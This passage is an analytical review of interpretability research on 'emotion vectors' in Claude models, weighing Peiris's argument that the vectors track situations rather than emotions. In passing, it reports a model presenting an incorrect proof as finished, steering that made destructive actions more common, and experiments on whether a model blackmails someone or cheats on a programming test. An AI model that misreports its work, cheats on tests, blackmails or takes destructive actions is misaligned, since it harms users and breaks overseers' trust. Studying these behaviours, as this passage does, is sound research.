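Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the Claude vectors represent emotions at all. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from stories about desperation may instead represent being under pressure with few options. Anthropic's method can't separate the emotion from the situation, because the stories contain both.

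Peiris cites an example from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. As the model attempted an impossible proof, the "desperate" vector rose while it was stuck and fell once it settled on a trivial approach. Vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that a change of situation, from having no path to having one, explains this better than an emotion does. But a person who wrongly believed they had finished a proof would also feel satisfied, so the example does little to show which explanation is right.

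In a stronger example from Peiris, steering with "paranoia", an emotion, and with "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model stop and think before destructive actions. Both may put the model into a generally careful mode, in which case "emotion" is too narrow a description. Pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, which also doesn't fit the idea of a reward area well.

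For EmotionAttack, the situational reading is at least as natural as the emotional one, since news of a death is sad but also calls for a response. A vector that became active after "Your friend Bob is dead" could represent the sadness or the need to respond.

The work on Claude also hasn't shown that emotion vectors cause losses on benchmarks like those in the 2024 paper. In steering, researchers add a vector directly to the model at a strength they choose, and a sentence in a prompt may have a far weaker effect. The work also mainly measured choices, such as whether to blackmail someone or cheat on a programming test, and a model can choose badly without getting worse at arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions in animals and people, whereas Claude's vectors alter its output without a comparable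 reorganisation. Distress plausibly impairs human performance through this kind of disruption, so the vectors give little reason to expect a model to do worse at a task for the same reason as a distressed person.

Anthropic also found that the vectors mostly reflect the emotional content relevant to what the model is writing at that moment, rather than a lasting mood. In a story they follow a character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to Claude's. If GPT-4 worked similarly, news of Bob's death might well have activated something like sadness, and a reply offering condolences would have kept it active. But there is no obvious reason for it to persist while the model adds two numbers.
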